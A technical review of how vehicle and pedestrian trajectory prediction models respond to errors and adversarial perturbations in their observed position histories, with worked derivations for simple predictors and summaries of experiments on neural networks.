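# Sensitivity of trajectory prediction models to perturbations in their input history

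## What trajectory predictors take in and how sensitivity is measured

Trajectory prediction forecasts where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds from a record of their recent positions. In an automated vehicle, it sits between perception, which detects and tracks the objects around the car, and planning, which chooses the car's own path. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts as the primary inputs to motion planning. If the forecast shows a neighbouring car cutting in, the planner may brake even if that car's driver does not intend to cut in.

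A trajectory predictor takes in an observation history, which is a sequence of past states for each road user. Each state includes a position and often a speed and heading. These values come from sensors and tracking software, so they contain errors, and an attacker could add more. Researchers study how much such perturbations change the forecast and whether the effect depends on which observed positions are perturbed.

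### The task and its usual settings

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) define the task formally in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. At each timestep, the model receives a fixed number of past states for every road user in view, up to and including the current one, and predicts a fixed number of future positions for each. The window then moves forward one timestep and the model predicts again. A wrong position therefore stays in the input for several forecasts, entering as the newest point in the history and moving back one place each timestep until it drops out.

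Most models also take in the histories of the neighbours, and many use a map of lanes and crossings. Some predict one path, while others predict several because the history alone may not show whether a driver near a junction will turn or go straight on. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) compares five models that each predict six candidate paths, with a confidence score for each. Training data are plentiful because the correct answer, what the road user did next, is already in the recording.

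Sensitivity studies repeatedly use three sets of recordings. ETH and UCY, which researchers nearly always use together, contain tracks, taken from video, of people walking on university campuses and in pedestrian zones. nuScenes and Argoverse 2 come from cars fitted with sensors and driven in city traffic.

| Dataset | Observed timesteps | Forecast timesteps | Interval | Forecast length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
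| ETH/UCY | 8 | 12 | 0.4 s | 4.8 s |
| nuScenes, as in the attack study by Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 12 | 0.5 s | 6 s |
| Argoverse 2 | 50 | 60 | 0.1 s | 6 s |

The number of observed positions can vary slightly even within one study. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) gave some pedestrian models nine observed positions and others eight, following the benchmark or code that each model came with. The differences between datasets are larger and matter more when comparing results by timestep. One disturbed position is a quarter of the nuScenes history but a fiftieth of the Argoverse 2 history, and the last observed position comes half a second after the previous one in nuScenes but a tenth of a second after it in Argoverse 2.

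In these experiments, a "clean" history is one left as the dataset recorded it, and it is not exact. Salehi and colleagues point out that the Argoverse 2 tracks went through extensive offline processing, which a car on the road can't do because it has no access to the future. Even so, Wilson and colleagues list imperfect tracking among the dataset's limitations.

### Measuring the error of a forecast

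Two measures dominate. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between forecast and true position, averaged over all forecast timesteps. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last timestep alone. With $\hat{p}_t$ for the forecast position, $p_t$ for the true one and $T$ for the number of forecast timesteps:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert$$

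Suppose a car drives straight at 10 metres per second, and a model forecasts its position at three timesteps, one second apart. The true positions are 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead. Predicted path A has the right speed but drifts left by 1, 2 and 3 metres, so its ADE is 2 metres and its FDE is 3 metres. Predicted path B stays in the lane but lags by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, so its ADE is 1 metre and its FDE is 1.5 metres.

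If the model offers both paths, the score depends on the rules. The best-of-K measures, minADE and minFDE, count only the best of K candidates. With K = 2 the model scores 1 and 1.5 metres. With K = 1 only the path with the highest confidence counts, and if that is path A the scores are 2 and 3. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no counted candidate ends within 2 metres of the true final position, so the example is a miss at K = 1 and a hit at K = 2. (Papers differ on what "best" means. Salehi and colleagues choose the candidate with the nearest endpoint, while the usual ETH/UCY procedure picks the one with the lowest ADE.)

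Best-of-K scores overstate how well a model would serve a planner, which can't know in advance which candidate will turn out best. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, object to scoring the best of 20 samples because practical systems usually plan around one forecast per pedestrian. The choice of metric also affects what a sensitivity test can detect. A perturbation might leave all six of a model's candidate paths unchanged but reverse their ranking. minADE over the six would not change, even though the top-ranked forecast could now be badly wrong.

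Displacement errors also ignore direction. A forecast 2 metres too far ahead has the same error as one 2 metres into the next lane, though the planner may respond quite differently to each. Zhang and colleagues therefore added separate measures of deviation to the left, right, front and rear. They treated an average deviation of half a lane width, about 1.85 metres, as likely to alter a car's decisions.

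Saadatnejad and colleagues define collision rate as the percentage of cases in which the forecast path of a chosen pedestrian comes within 0.2 metres of a neighbour's forecast path. This measure does not use the recorded future, because people seldom walk into each other and a forecast in which they do is suspect whatever actually happened.

### The models

The simplest forecaster, the constant-velocity model, has no learned parameters. It repeats the displacement between the last two observed positions at every forecast timestep and ignores all older positions. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) justifies this on the grounds that a pedestrian's most recent movement is the most relevant guide to the next one. Researchers mostly use the model as a baseline.

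Recurrent networks read the history one timestep at a time and carry forward a running summary called the hidden state. The usual type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Social-LSTM (2016) encodes each pedestrian's path with an LSTM and pools the hidden states of neighbours, so that a forecast can account for people nearby. Trajectron++ (2020) also encodes histories with LSTMs, and adds a graph that represents how strongly each road user influences the others. The network then forecasts actions, and finally a dynamics model (a few equations of motion) turns them into a path that starts from the current position and velocity (Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues, *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, 2024).

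Transformers need not process their input in order. Their central operation, attention, computes how much weight each element of the input should give to every other element, so an old timestep can influence the result as directly as a recent one. AgentFormer (2021) uses a form of attention that treats a road user's own past differently from the pasts of others. It forecasts in relative coordinates and adds the current position back at the end.

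QCNet is a more recent transformer, and *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) ranks its encoder among the most effective in academia and industry. The encoder alternates attention across time, between road users and the map, and among road users, and it keeps a separate set of learned features for every observed timestep. *DeMo++* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a hybrid, though it is often listed as a transformer. It processes each history with Mamba blocks, a newer kind of sequence network that scans the timesteps in order much as a recurrent network does, and then uses a transformer to relate the road users to one another and to the map.

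### The agent-centred frame

The choice of coordinates affects how sensitive these models are. According to Cui, Casas and colleagues (2022) in *GoRela*, the predominant approach is to encode the scene separately from the viewpoint of each road user whose path the model is to forecast. Su, Douillard and colleagues (2022), in *Narrowing the coordinate-frame gap in behavior prediction models*, define this agent-centred frame as having its origin at the road user's centre and its first axis along the road user's heading. A car going north in Pittsburgh and a car going east in Austin then give the network similar inputs if they have moved in the same way through similar surroundings. The network therefore doesn't have to learn from examples that a left turn is the same manoeuvre in every place and direction.

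Su and colleagues report that agent-centred models generally beat scene-centred ones, which place all road users in one shared frame. However, agent-centred models need more computation because they must re-encode the scene for each road user. QCNet avoids much of this extra computation. According to *QCNeXt* (2023), which describes a later model with the same encoder, each road user and map element has its own local frame in space and time, and the network receives the relations between them as relative positions.

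Suppose that the last observed position is half a metre too far left and the rest of the history is correct. The agent-centred frame has its origin at the last position, so the error shifts the older positions, the lanes and the neighbours half a metre to the right. When the software converts the forecast back into street coordinates, it shifts the forecast half a metre to the left. The same error in an older position would displace only that point.

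A wrong heading at the last timestep rotates the entire scene in the network's input. If the network still predicted the same path relative to that heading, a 2-degree error would move a forecast point 50 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres. A network could in principle correct for this, because the lanes in its input rotate too, but whether trained networks do so has to be tested.

### Three things that "sensitivity" can mean

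Studies may measure sensitivity by how far the forecast moves or by how much its error rises. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a test of driving models under sensor disturbances, measures both the distance between the forecasts made with and without the disturbance and the increase in average displacement error (ADE).

They can disagree completely. Suppose path A from the earlier example is the model's only forecast, and a perturbation flips it from the left of the true path to the right. Its three points move by 2, 4 and 6 metres, an average of 4, but its ADE stays at 2 metres. A study that measured only error would therefore find the model insensitive to the perturbation. If the perturbation had moved the forecast onto the true path, the study would have recorded an improvement.

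Such lucky improvements are common in practice. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) deleted irrelevant road users from traffic scenes and found that the error fell in a large share of cases, so gains and losses partly cancelled in the average. They therefore took the absolute change in minADE for each scene before averaging. They also compared the forecasts for the original and altered scenes directly, reasoning that the recorded future is only one of several ways a person might correctly have driven.

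Percentage increases in error can also mislead. Gibson and colleagues define sensitivity as the rise in ADE divided by the original ADE. An increase from 0.1 to 1.1 metres therefore counts as 1,000 percent, and one from 2 to 3 metres as 50 percent, although both are increases of one metre. The ratio can grow without limit as the original error approaches zero, so very large percentages in this literature may reflect the accuracy of the original forecast as much as the damage done by the perturbation.

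Neither measure shows whether the forecast should have changed. Roelofs and colleagues could address this in their test by having human labellers identify the road users that might have influenced the car, then removing the others on the assumption that the true future would stay the same. It is harder to know how a forecast should respond to a changed history. If a pedestrian's last observed position shifts half a metre towards the kerb, the shift may be a measurement error, in which case the future is unchanged and a good forecast should hardly move. But the pedestrian may instead have taken a step towards the road, and a forecast that ignored it would be dangerous.

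*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus et al., 2025) shows how altering only a car's past can make the measured error misleading. Suppose a car is about to turn left, and an attacker alters its past path until the model forecasts something else. The error against the recorded left turn is large, but the altered past may have put the car in a state from which it could no longer make the turn. The forecast would then be right for the altered history. The paper therefore alters the future along with the past, and requires both to be physically possible for a vehicle and to preserve the original manoeuvre. The benchmark in *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros et al., 2025) uses the same kind of limit. This limit removes impossible cases, but perhaps not unlikely ones. A car that has drifted right and slowed may still be able to turn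 left, but a model that predicts it won't has not clearly made a mistake.

### Random noise, adversarial perturbations and who could cause them

Experimenters add random noise to the history by drawing each error from a distribution, usually a Gaussian centred on zero, without regard to its effect on the forecast. They find an adversarial perturbation by searching for the change, within a size limit, that most degrades the forecast.

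A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, which give the direction to move each observed position to increase the error fastest. Projected gradient descent takes a small step in that direction, reduces the perturbation to the permitted size if it has grown too large, and repeats, often a hundred times. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation for this, which keeps a group of candidate perturbations and moves them towards the ones that have worked best.

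The noise and attack sizes quoted in papers aren't directly comparable. Saadatnejad and colleagues cap their attack at 0.2 metres per observed point. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in each of two coordinates displaces a point by 0.25 metres on average, and moves about one point in seven by more than 0.4 metres. If the attack does more damage than this noise despite its smaller budget, the reason is that its displacements are chosen to cause damage.

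Ordinary input errors have several sources. Sensors get less precise with distance and in bad weather or light. Salehi and colleagues model this error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre per metre of distance, or 14 centimetres at 140 metres. For pedestrians, Saadatnejad and colleagues cite localisation methods whose average error exceeds 0.2 metres. A tracker can also lose an object briefly or confuse it with another. Cars may also receive the positions of hidden road users from other vehicles (V2X, or "vehicle to everything"), and any error in the sender's estimate of its own position carries over to every object it reports. For V2X data, Salehi and colleagues test standard deviations of up to 2 metres, and up to 5 metres as an extreme.

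Attackers can perturb the input history through the same channels. Gibson and colleagues consider an attacker who sends false V2X messages or tampers with sensors, and who needs no access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who drives a real car along a crafted path near the victim, for instance so that the car seems about to change lanes but goes straight on. The path must be physically possible and not so strange that the victim's software flags it.

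The correct future to score a forecast against depends on the source of the perturbation. A sensor fault, tracking error or false message doesn't change how the road user actually moved, so the recorded future is still correct. If a driver physically follows a crafted path, the recorded future is no longer the right reference because it continues a different path, but many attack studies still score the forecast against it.

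## What the arithmetic of extrapolation implies for each timestep

Some sensitivity to the history comes from extrapolation itself, regardless of what a network has learned. Simple predictors show how much, because their forecasts are weighted sums of the observed positions, and the weight on each position is its per-timestep sensitivity. If the weight is 3, moving that position by 1 metre moves the forecast by 3 metres. The weights and worked numbers below are original calculations from the predictors' definitions unless a source is cited. Most use the ETH/UCY setting of 8 observed and 12 forecast positions, 0.4 seconds apart.

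### Constant velocity

Let $p_0$ be the last observed position, $p_{-1}$ the one before it, and $\hat{p}_k$ the forecast $k$ timesteps ahead. The constant-velocity forecast is then

$$\hat{p}_k = p_0 + k\,(p_0 - p_{-1}) = (1+k)\,p_0 - k\,p_{-1}$$

An error $e$ in the last position therefore moves the twelfth forecast position by $13e$, and the twelve forecast positions by $7.5e$ on average. Of the $13e$, $e$ comes from the wrong starting position and $12e$ from the wrong velocity. The same error in the previous position moves the forecast the opposite way, by $12e$ at the twelfth position and $6.5e$ on average. The six older positions have a weight of zero.

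Errors in the last two positions can cancel or add when the velocity is estimated. If both errors have size $e$ and point the same way, the estimated velocity is still right and the whole forecast shifts by $e$. If they point in opposite directions, the final position moves by $25e$. Finding this perturbation doesn't require gradients. At 0.2 metres per point, the cap that Saadatnejad and colleagues set on their attack, it moves the forecast by 5 metres at the end and 2.8 metres on average.

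If each coordinate of each position has an independent random error with standard deviation $s$, the error in each coordinate of the final forecast position has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{13^2 + 12^2}\,s$, or about $17.7s$. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* acknowledges this weakness and attributes it to the model's lack of filtering.

Real errors are often less harmful than this because they aren't independent. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) compares forecasts for the same pedestrians in Zara01, a UCY scene, made from hand-annotated positions and from positions that software estimated from the video. The estimates had a root-mean-square error of 0.59 metres. Two seconds ahead, the constant-velocity model's error was 0.39 metres when it used the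 annotations and 2.63 metres when it used the estimates. Assuming that each pedestrian would stay at the last estimated position gave a smaller error of 2.36 metres.

Two seconds is five timesteps, so the weights are 6 and −5, and independent errors of 0.59 metres would have produced a forecast error of about 4.6 metres. The reported error is smaller, probably because successive estimates were wrong in similar ways. A correlation of about 0.69 between one error and the next (counting any constant bias) reproduces the reported forecast errors at all four horizons to within about 2 centimetres. The shared part of the error shifts the forecast by its own size, but the part that changes between timesteps goes into the velocity, which the extrapolation multiplies.

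### A straight line through all eight positions

The constant-velocity model depends on two positions because it measures velocity over a single timestep. An alternative is to fit a straight line to all eight positions by least squares, as a steady function of time, and extend it. The weight on the position at timestep $i$, where $i$ runs from 0 for the newest to −7 for the oldest, is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{8} + \frac{(k+3.5)(i+3.5)}{42}$$

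Here −3.5 is the average timestep in the history and 42 is the sum of the squared distances from it. For the twelfth forecast position, the weights from newest to oldest are 1.42, 1.05, 0.68, 0.31, −0.06, −0.43, −0.80 and −1.17. The oldest position has nearly as much influence as the newest, while the fifth newest has almost none. Independent noise in the history gives this forecast position a standard deviation of $2.4s$, about a seventh of the value under constant-velocity extrapolation.

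Most of that gain comes from the longer baseline rather than from averaging. Taking the velocity from the first and last of the eight positions gives weights of 2.71 and −1.71 and a final standard deviation of $3.2s$, even though this predictor also uses just two positions.

The line through the oldest and newest positions also does better than the fitted line against an attacker. If the attacker can move each position by up to 0.2 metres, the final forecast moves by at most 0.89 metres, compared with 1.18 for the fitted line and 5 for constant velocity. No weighted sum of eight positions can lower that maximum below 0.89 metres and still forecast steady, straight motion correctly. To forecast 12 timesteps ahead from positions at most 7 timesteps old, the negative weights must total at least 12/7 in magnitude, and the positive weights must total one more than that. The magnitudes of all the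 weights therefore sum to at least 31/7, and multiplying this by 0.2 metres gives 0.89 metres.

A predictor can also leave out the newest position. A line through $p_{-1}$ and $p_{-7}$ is still exact for someone walking steadily, and the standard deviation of its final predicted position is $3.8s$. A predictor that extrapolates therefore has to rely on the newest positions only if it estimates velocity over a short baseline.

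De Persis and Tesi (2026), in *Machines that Predict Trajectories from Templates*, prove a general version of this for linear systems. Different linear maps from past to future can give the same forecast for every history the system could produce, but different forecasts for histories it could not. All the predictors above make identical forecasts for a perfectly steady walk. Their forecasts differ only when the history contains a perturbation or a real change of motion, so accuracy on clean, steady tracks is a poor guide to per-timestep sensitivity.

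De Persis and Tesi also show that a least-squares predictor projects the noisy history onto the set of possible histories and then extrapolates, so noise affects the prediction only to the extent that it resembles real motion. Eight errors in one coordinate can vary in eight independent ways, and a straight-line fit removes all but two, a constant shift and a steady drift.

Allowing for more kinds of motion makes a forecast more sensitive to noise. Fitting a parabola to the eight positions, which allows for constant acceleration, raises the final standard deviation from $2.4s$ to $18.3s$. That is slightly worse than constant velocity, despite using the whole history. *SANDO*, a planner for robots moving among unknown obstacles, includes acceleration when its tracker estimates the current state, so that it can follow a person who stops or turns, but drops acceleration from the forecast. *SANDO*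 (2026) explains that an error in velocity produces a position error that grows in proportion to time, whereas an error in acceleration produces one that grows with time squared.

### Why the sensitivities sum to one

The weights in each of these predictors add up to one: 13 − 12, for example, or 2.71 − 1.71. The same holds for any predictor whose forecast shifts by the same amount as the history. If $F$ is the forecast position and $c$ a shift applied to all eight observed positions, the condition is

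$$F(p_{-7}+c,\ \ldots,\ p_0+c) = F(p_{-7},\ \ldots,\ p_0) + c$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$, at $c = 0$, gives

$$\sum_{i=-7}^{0} \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i} = I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each term is a 2-by-2 matrix because an error in either coordinate of an observed position may affect either coordinate of the forecast. Summed over all timesteps, sideways errors move the forecast sideways with a total weight of one and have no net effect on how far ahead it lies. $F$ does not have to be linear. A neural network's sensitivities can differ from one history to the next, but for every history at which the network is differentiable they have the same sum.

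No training method can make such a predictor insensitive to every timestep, because the weights must sum to one and lowering one means raising others. This rule sets no upper limit on individual weights. For example, a parabola through the last three positions has weights of 91, −168 and 78 at the twelfth predicted timestep, from newest to oldest position. These also sum to one, and the prediction is most sensitive to the second-newest position.

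An agent-centred model that subtracts the last position from its inputs and adds it back at the end satisfies the rule by construction. Its sensitivity to the last position is one minus the sum of its sensitivities to the older ones. The coordinate system alone would give the last position a sensitivity of one, even if the network ignored the older positions. With the orientation held fixed, a sensitivity above one has to come from how the network uses the older positions.

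When a model also uses a map or neighbours, the rule applies to a shift of the whole scene, including lanes and other road users. Moving only one pedestrian's history 0.2 metres closer to the kerb may reasonably change the forecast by more or less than 0.2 metres. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* found that networks given absolute positions learn the usual walking directions of their training scenes, so they may break the rule even without a map.

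Sensitivity is also harder to interpret when the inputs are displacements between successive positions. Moving one observed position lengthens one displacement and shortens the next by the same amount, so sensitivity to displacements has to be converted into sensitivity to positions. The predictor that takes its velocity from the first and last positions gives all seven displacements an equal weight of 1.71, so the effects of moving any of the six positions in between cancel exactly.

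### What old positions cost when motion changes

Suppose a pedestrian has been walking at 1.3 metres per second, or 0.52 metres per timestep, and the last two observed positions are identical. The pedestrian may have stopped, or the tracker may have lost them for one timestep and repeated the old position while they walked on. The observed history is the same in both cases, but 4.8 seconds later the true positions are 6.76 metres apart.

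The constant-velocity model forecasts no movement, which is exactly right if the pedestrian stopped but wrong by the full 6.76 metres if the tracker repeated a position. The straight-line fit is off by only 0.74 metres if the pedestrian kept walking, but it overshoots a real stop by 6.02 metres. Even after the pedestrian has stood still for 1.2 seconds, so that four positions coincide, it overshoots by 4.1 metres.

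Any weighted sum that is exact for steady motion has the same trade-off. If its weight on the last position is $w$, between 0 and 13, its error is $0.52w$ metres when the last position is false and $0.52(13-w)$ metres when the stop is real. The two errors always total 6.76 metres, so reducing the error from a false last position by one metre increases the overshoot after a real stop by one metre.

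Whether noise or old information adds more error depends on the data. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, tried both ways of estimating velocity on recorded vehicles from Argoverse 2. The average displacement error over 6 seconds was 4.65 metres with the velocity from the last two positions and 8.35 metres with the mean velocity over the 5-second history. On these tracks, which were processed offline, old information clearly added more error than noise did. In Taiwo and Ekechi's video estimates, by contrast, the pedestrians' motion changes little and there is a great deal of noise.

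These results also show that models called "constant velocity" can have different sensitivities. Gadzhiev and Morochko suspect that the weaker baseline published with Argoverse 2, which had an error of 7.75 metres, used the mean velocity. In *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019) similarly complain that two earlier papers on motorway forecasting built their "constant velocity" filters differently and reported different errors, and that neither gave enough detail to be reproduced.

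### How a Kalman filter sets the balance

A Kalman filter keeps running estimates of position and velocity. At each timestep it predicts the next position, compares that with the new measurement, and corrects both estimates by a fraction of the difference. The larger the fractions, the more the estimates depend on the newest positions and the less they depend on older ones.

Mercat and colleagues describe a version for vehicles in which velocity is nearly constant, changed only by small random accelerations that average zero. The sizes of these accelerations and of the measurement errors determine how much weight the filter gives a new position relative to its own prediction. Mercat and colleagues fitted both sizes to recorded traffic by choosing the values that made the recorded futures most probable. The filter processes 3 seconds of history at five positions per second, then repeats its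 prediction step 25 times, without corrections, to forecast the next 5 seconds.

When measurements arrive at regular intervals, the correction fractions settle to constants, $\alpha$ for position and $\beta$ for velocity, with velocity measured per timestep. The weight on the last position is $\alpha + k\beta$. Setting both constants to one gives the constant-velocity model.

The best values of the fractions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend only on the tracking index, which is the typical random acceleration times the square of the sampling interval, divided by the typical measurement error. For a pedestrian observed every 0.4 seconds with an error of 0.2 metres, accelerations of about 1.25 metres per second squared give an index of 1, for which $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Accelerations a tenth as large give an index of 0.1, for which $\alpha = 0.36$ and $\beta = 0.08$.

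The table compares these filters with the earlier predictors at the twelfth forecast timestep. The filters' noise figures come from substituting those fractions into the closed-form error covariance in *Topics in Mitigating Radar Bias* (2008).

| Predictor | Weight on last position | Final standard deviation | Error if the pedestrian stopped | Error if the tracker repeated a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
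| Constant velocity | 13 | 17.7s | 0 m | 6.76 m |
| Kalman filter, index 1 | 6.75 | 7.5s | 3.25 m | 3.51 m |
| Velocity from first and last positions | 2.71 | 3.2s | 5.35 m | 1.41 m |
| Straight-line fit | 1.42 | 2.4s | 6.02 m | 0.74 m |
| Kalman filter, index 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.7s | 6.07 m | 0.69 m |

The filter with an index of 0.1 appears to be less affected by noise than the straight-line fit, but only because the covariance formula assumes that the filter has run long enough to settle, which means it has used more than eight positions.

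Taiwo and Ekechi tried a filter of this kind on their video estimates, tuning it on the first half of each recording and testing it on different people in the second half. It reduced the 2-second error from 2.63 to 1.46 metres in Zara01, but the improvement in Hotel, a scene from ETH, was negligible, from 2.12 to 2.06 metres. A filter with settled fractions also gives every new measurement the same weight, whether or not it looks plausible. A neural network can in principle vary the weight it gives each measurement with the situation, for instance by treating a sudden stop at a kerb differently from one in an open square.

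### Errors in heading

An error sideways to the direction of travel changes the estimated heading. If the last position of a pedestrian taking 0.52-metre steps is 0.2 metres too far left, and the heading comes from the last two positions, the estimate turns left by

$$\arctan\left(\frac{0.2}{0.52}\right) \approx 21^\circ$$

The same 0.2-metre error in the previous position turns the predicted path 21 degrees to the right, and errors of that size in opposite directions at the two positions turn it 38 degrees. If the heading comes from the straight-line fit, the error in the last position adds only 0.2/12 metres of sideways movement per timestep, which turns the path less than 2 degrees.

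Under constant velocity, the final forecast position is 2.6 metres to the side, again 13 times the error. If an agent-centred network gets its heading this way, the rest of its input also turns by 21 degrees. Taking the heading from another source can avoid this. Argoverse 2 provides a heading with each position, which Gadzhiev and Morochko used to rotate their inputs. In a working car, though, the tracker may have inferred the heading from noisy positions.

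The heading error caused by a given position error depends on the distance covered between observations. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 5 metres in half a second, so a 0.2-metre sideways error turns its heading by 2.3 degrees. At 0.1-second intervals, the car moves only 1 metre between observations, and the same sideways error turns its heading by 11 degrees. For a car moving at 1 metre per second, observed at the same interval, the heading error is 63 degrees. When a road user is standing still, the last displacement is entirely error and its direction is arbitrary.

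### The effect of the sampling interval

Short intervals amplify errors in speed estimates in the same way. An error of 0.1 metres in the last position changes the estimated velocity by 0.2 metres per second if the previous observation was half a second earlier, and by 1 metre per second if it was a tenth of a second earlier. A constant-velocity forecast of $H$ seconds, made from observations $\Delta t$ seconds apart, gives the last position a weight of $1 + H/\Delta t$. For a 6-second forecast, this weight is 13 at the nuScenes interval and 61 at the Argoverse 2 interval, so the same 0.1-metre error moves the final predicted position by 1.3 metres and 6.1 metres respectively.

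Frequent observations help a predictor that pools them. With independent errors, a straight-line fit to the 50 positions in an Argoverse 2 history has a final standard deviation of $0.84s$. Keeping only one position per second raises that to $2.6s$. The constant-velocity figure goes the other way, from about $86s$ to $9.2s$. (These figures exaggerate the danger at short intervals if, as seems likely, tracking errors a tenth of a second apart resemble each other and partly cancel in the velocity.)

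Gadzhiev and Morochko thinned the recorded Argoverse 2 histories from ten positions per second to one. The constant-velocity error rose from 4.40 to 5.09 metres, which suggests that noise in these processed tracks was too small to matter much for velocity, and that the longer baseline mainly made the estimate out of date. The constant-acceleration error fell from 10.24 to 5.98 metres, as expected from the arithmetic for noise. An acceleration estimate divides position errors by the square of the interval, so making the interval ten times longer reduces their effect on the estimate a hundredfold. In a parabola through the last three positions, a 1-centimetre error in the middle one moves the 6-second forecast by 37 metres at ten positions per second, and by about half a metre at one per second.

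The interval between observations also changes how much weight a well-tuned filter should give the last position. For a car with random accelerations of about 2 metres per second squared and measurement errors of 0.1 metres, the tracking index is 5 when observations are half a second apart, as in nuScenes, and 0.2 when they are a tenth of a second apart, as in Argoverse 2. The filter should follow the last position closely at the nuScenes rate and spread its weight over many positions at the Argoverse 2 rate. Heavy dependence on the last timestep alone is therefore harder to justify in an Argoverse 2 model than in a nuScenes one, provided that the measurement errors are independent.

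## Experiments that measure how much of the history models use

The weight a simple predictor gives each observed position follows from its definition, but finding out which positions affect a neural network's forecast takes experiments. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* investigated this because the constant-velocity model had outperformed every single-forecast network in the paper's comparison. Averaged over the five ETH/UCY scenes, the constant-velocity model had an ADE of 0.39 metres, against 0.44 and 0.45 for the two best networks. Either the six older positions, which the constant-velocity model ignores, held little useful information, or the networks failed to use it.

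### Gradients and retraining on pedestrian data

The study examined a small feed-forward network, which takes in the whole history at once, and RED, which processes it with a recurrent encoder. Both received the seven displacements between the eight positions. For each test track, the researchers summed the absolute values of all the forecast displacements and computed the gradient of this sum with respect to each observed displacement. The size of the gradient is the rate at which the sum changes when that displacement changes slightly. For each observed displacement, they added up the sizes over all test tracks, then scaled the seven totals to add up to 100 percent.

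The newest displacement had 68.2 percent of the influence in the feed-forward network and 80.3 percent in RED. The one before it had 8.1 and 8.3 percent, respectively. In the feed-forward network, the five older displacements had between 3.8 and 6 percent each, and their shares did not fall steadily with age.

These shares are for displacements, and the shares for positions differ. If a network extends a steady walk correctly and all seven displacements push the forecast the same way, the shares imply that the feed-forward network's twelfth forecast position has a weight of about 9.2 on the last observed position and −7.2 on the one before. For RED the weights are about 10.6 and −8.6, compared with 13 and −12 for constant velocity. The second-newest position matters almost as much as the newest because it is one end of the newest displacement.

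The gradient method reduces the whole forecast to one number, roughly the length of the predicted path, so it can miss a change in direction. If a pedestrian is walking diagonally across the coordinate grid, a slight turn in the forecast increases the displacements along one axis and reduces those along the other by the same amount, so the number does not change. The method also scales its results to total 100 percent, which removes their absolute size, so two networks could have identical shares even if one were ten times as sensitive as the other.

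Gradients also measure only how a prediction responds to small changes in its input. A network might, for example, extend the newest displacement unless it differs from the older ones by more than 30 centimetres, and use the older ones when it does. On clean tracks, the gradients would almost always give the older displacements no influence, even though the network would use them after a large error in the last position. The shares reported for ordinary histories may therefore not hold under large perturbations.

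The researchers also trained both networks on shorter histories, from seven displacements down to one. With a single displacement, the feed-forward network's ADE was 0.41 metres, against 0.42 with all seven, and RED's was 0.40 against 0.41. The standard deviation of the ADE across all the history lengths was only 2 or 3 millimetres. A network given one displacement, and no map or neighbours, can do little except extend it, perhaps by less at some speeds than at others, and the networks with the full history did no better.

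The choice of coordinates affected error far more than history length did. The feed-forward network's error was 0.74 metres with absolute positions as input, and fell to 0.42 metres with displacements as input and randomly rotated training tracks.

A later experiment on the same scenes gave a different result. Monti, Porrello and colleagues (2022), in *How many Observations are Enough?*, trained a transformer on eight observed positions and reached an ADE of 0.43 metres. The same network trained from scratch on the last two positions had an ADE of 0.57. They then trained a two-position network to reproduce the internal features of the eight-position network as well as the correct path, a technique called distillation, and the error fell to 0.46. (Their constant-velocity baseline has an error of 0.53 metres rather than 0.39, probably because the earlier study also scored tracks with as few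 as two future positions, so the absolute errors of the two studies are not comparable.)

The distilled network achieves most of what the larger network did while forecasting from only two positions per pedestrian. Ordinary training did not achieve this. When a model is retrained on less history, its error can therefore rise because training is harder, as well as because information is lost.

### Removing history from trained models

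Uhlemann and colleagues tested five pedestrian models with one, two and eight observed timesteps, without retraining them. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres on ETH/UCY for one forecast per pedestrian. The constant-velocity model had an error of 0.520 metres.

| Model | One timestep | Two timesteps | Eight timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.566 | 0.559 | 0.555 |
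| Social GAN | 0.757 | 0.764 | 0.774 |
| Social-Implicit | 1.110 | 0.745 | 0.733 |
| AgentFormer | 1.941 | 1.175 | 0.891 |
| Y-Net | 3.757 | 1.496 | 1.117 |

Using two timesteps of history instead of one changed the error of Trajectron++ and Social GAN, both recurrent networks, by less than a centimetre. It reduced the error of Y-Net, which draws the history onto a map of the scene, by more than 2 metres. Uhlemann and colleagues attribute the large drops in accuracy with one timestep to missing information about direction. Y-Net and AgentFormer do not explicitly process displacements or velocities, so they cannot infer a pedestrian's direction from one timestep. The other three models do process them, and their input for a single timestep can already include the pedestrian's latest movement.

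The result also depends on what replaced the missing timesteps. Uhlemann and colleagues filled them with zeros in most models, but in Y-Net they repeated the earliest position they had kept. When they kept only one timestep, Y-Net received eight copies of the same position, as if the person had been standing still. Y-Net may simply have responded to this apparent lack of movement, because its ADE of 3.76 metres is close to the roughly 3.4 metres that a forecast of no movement would give for someone walking at 1.3 metres per second.

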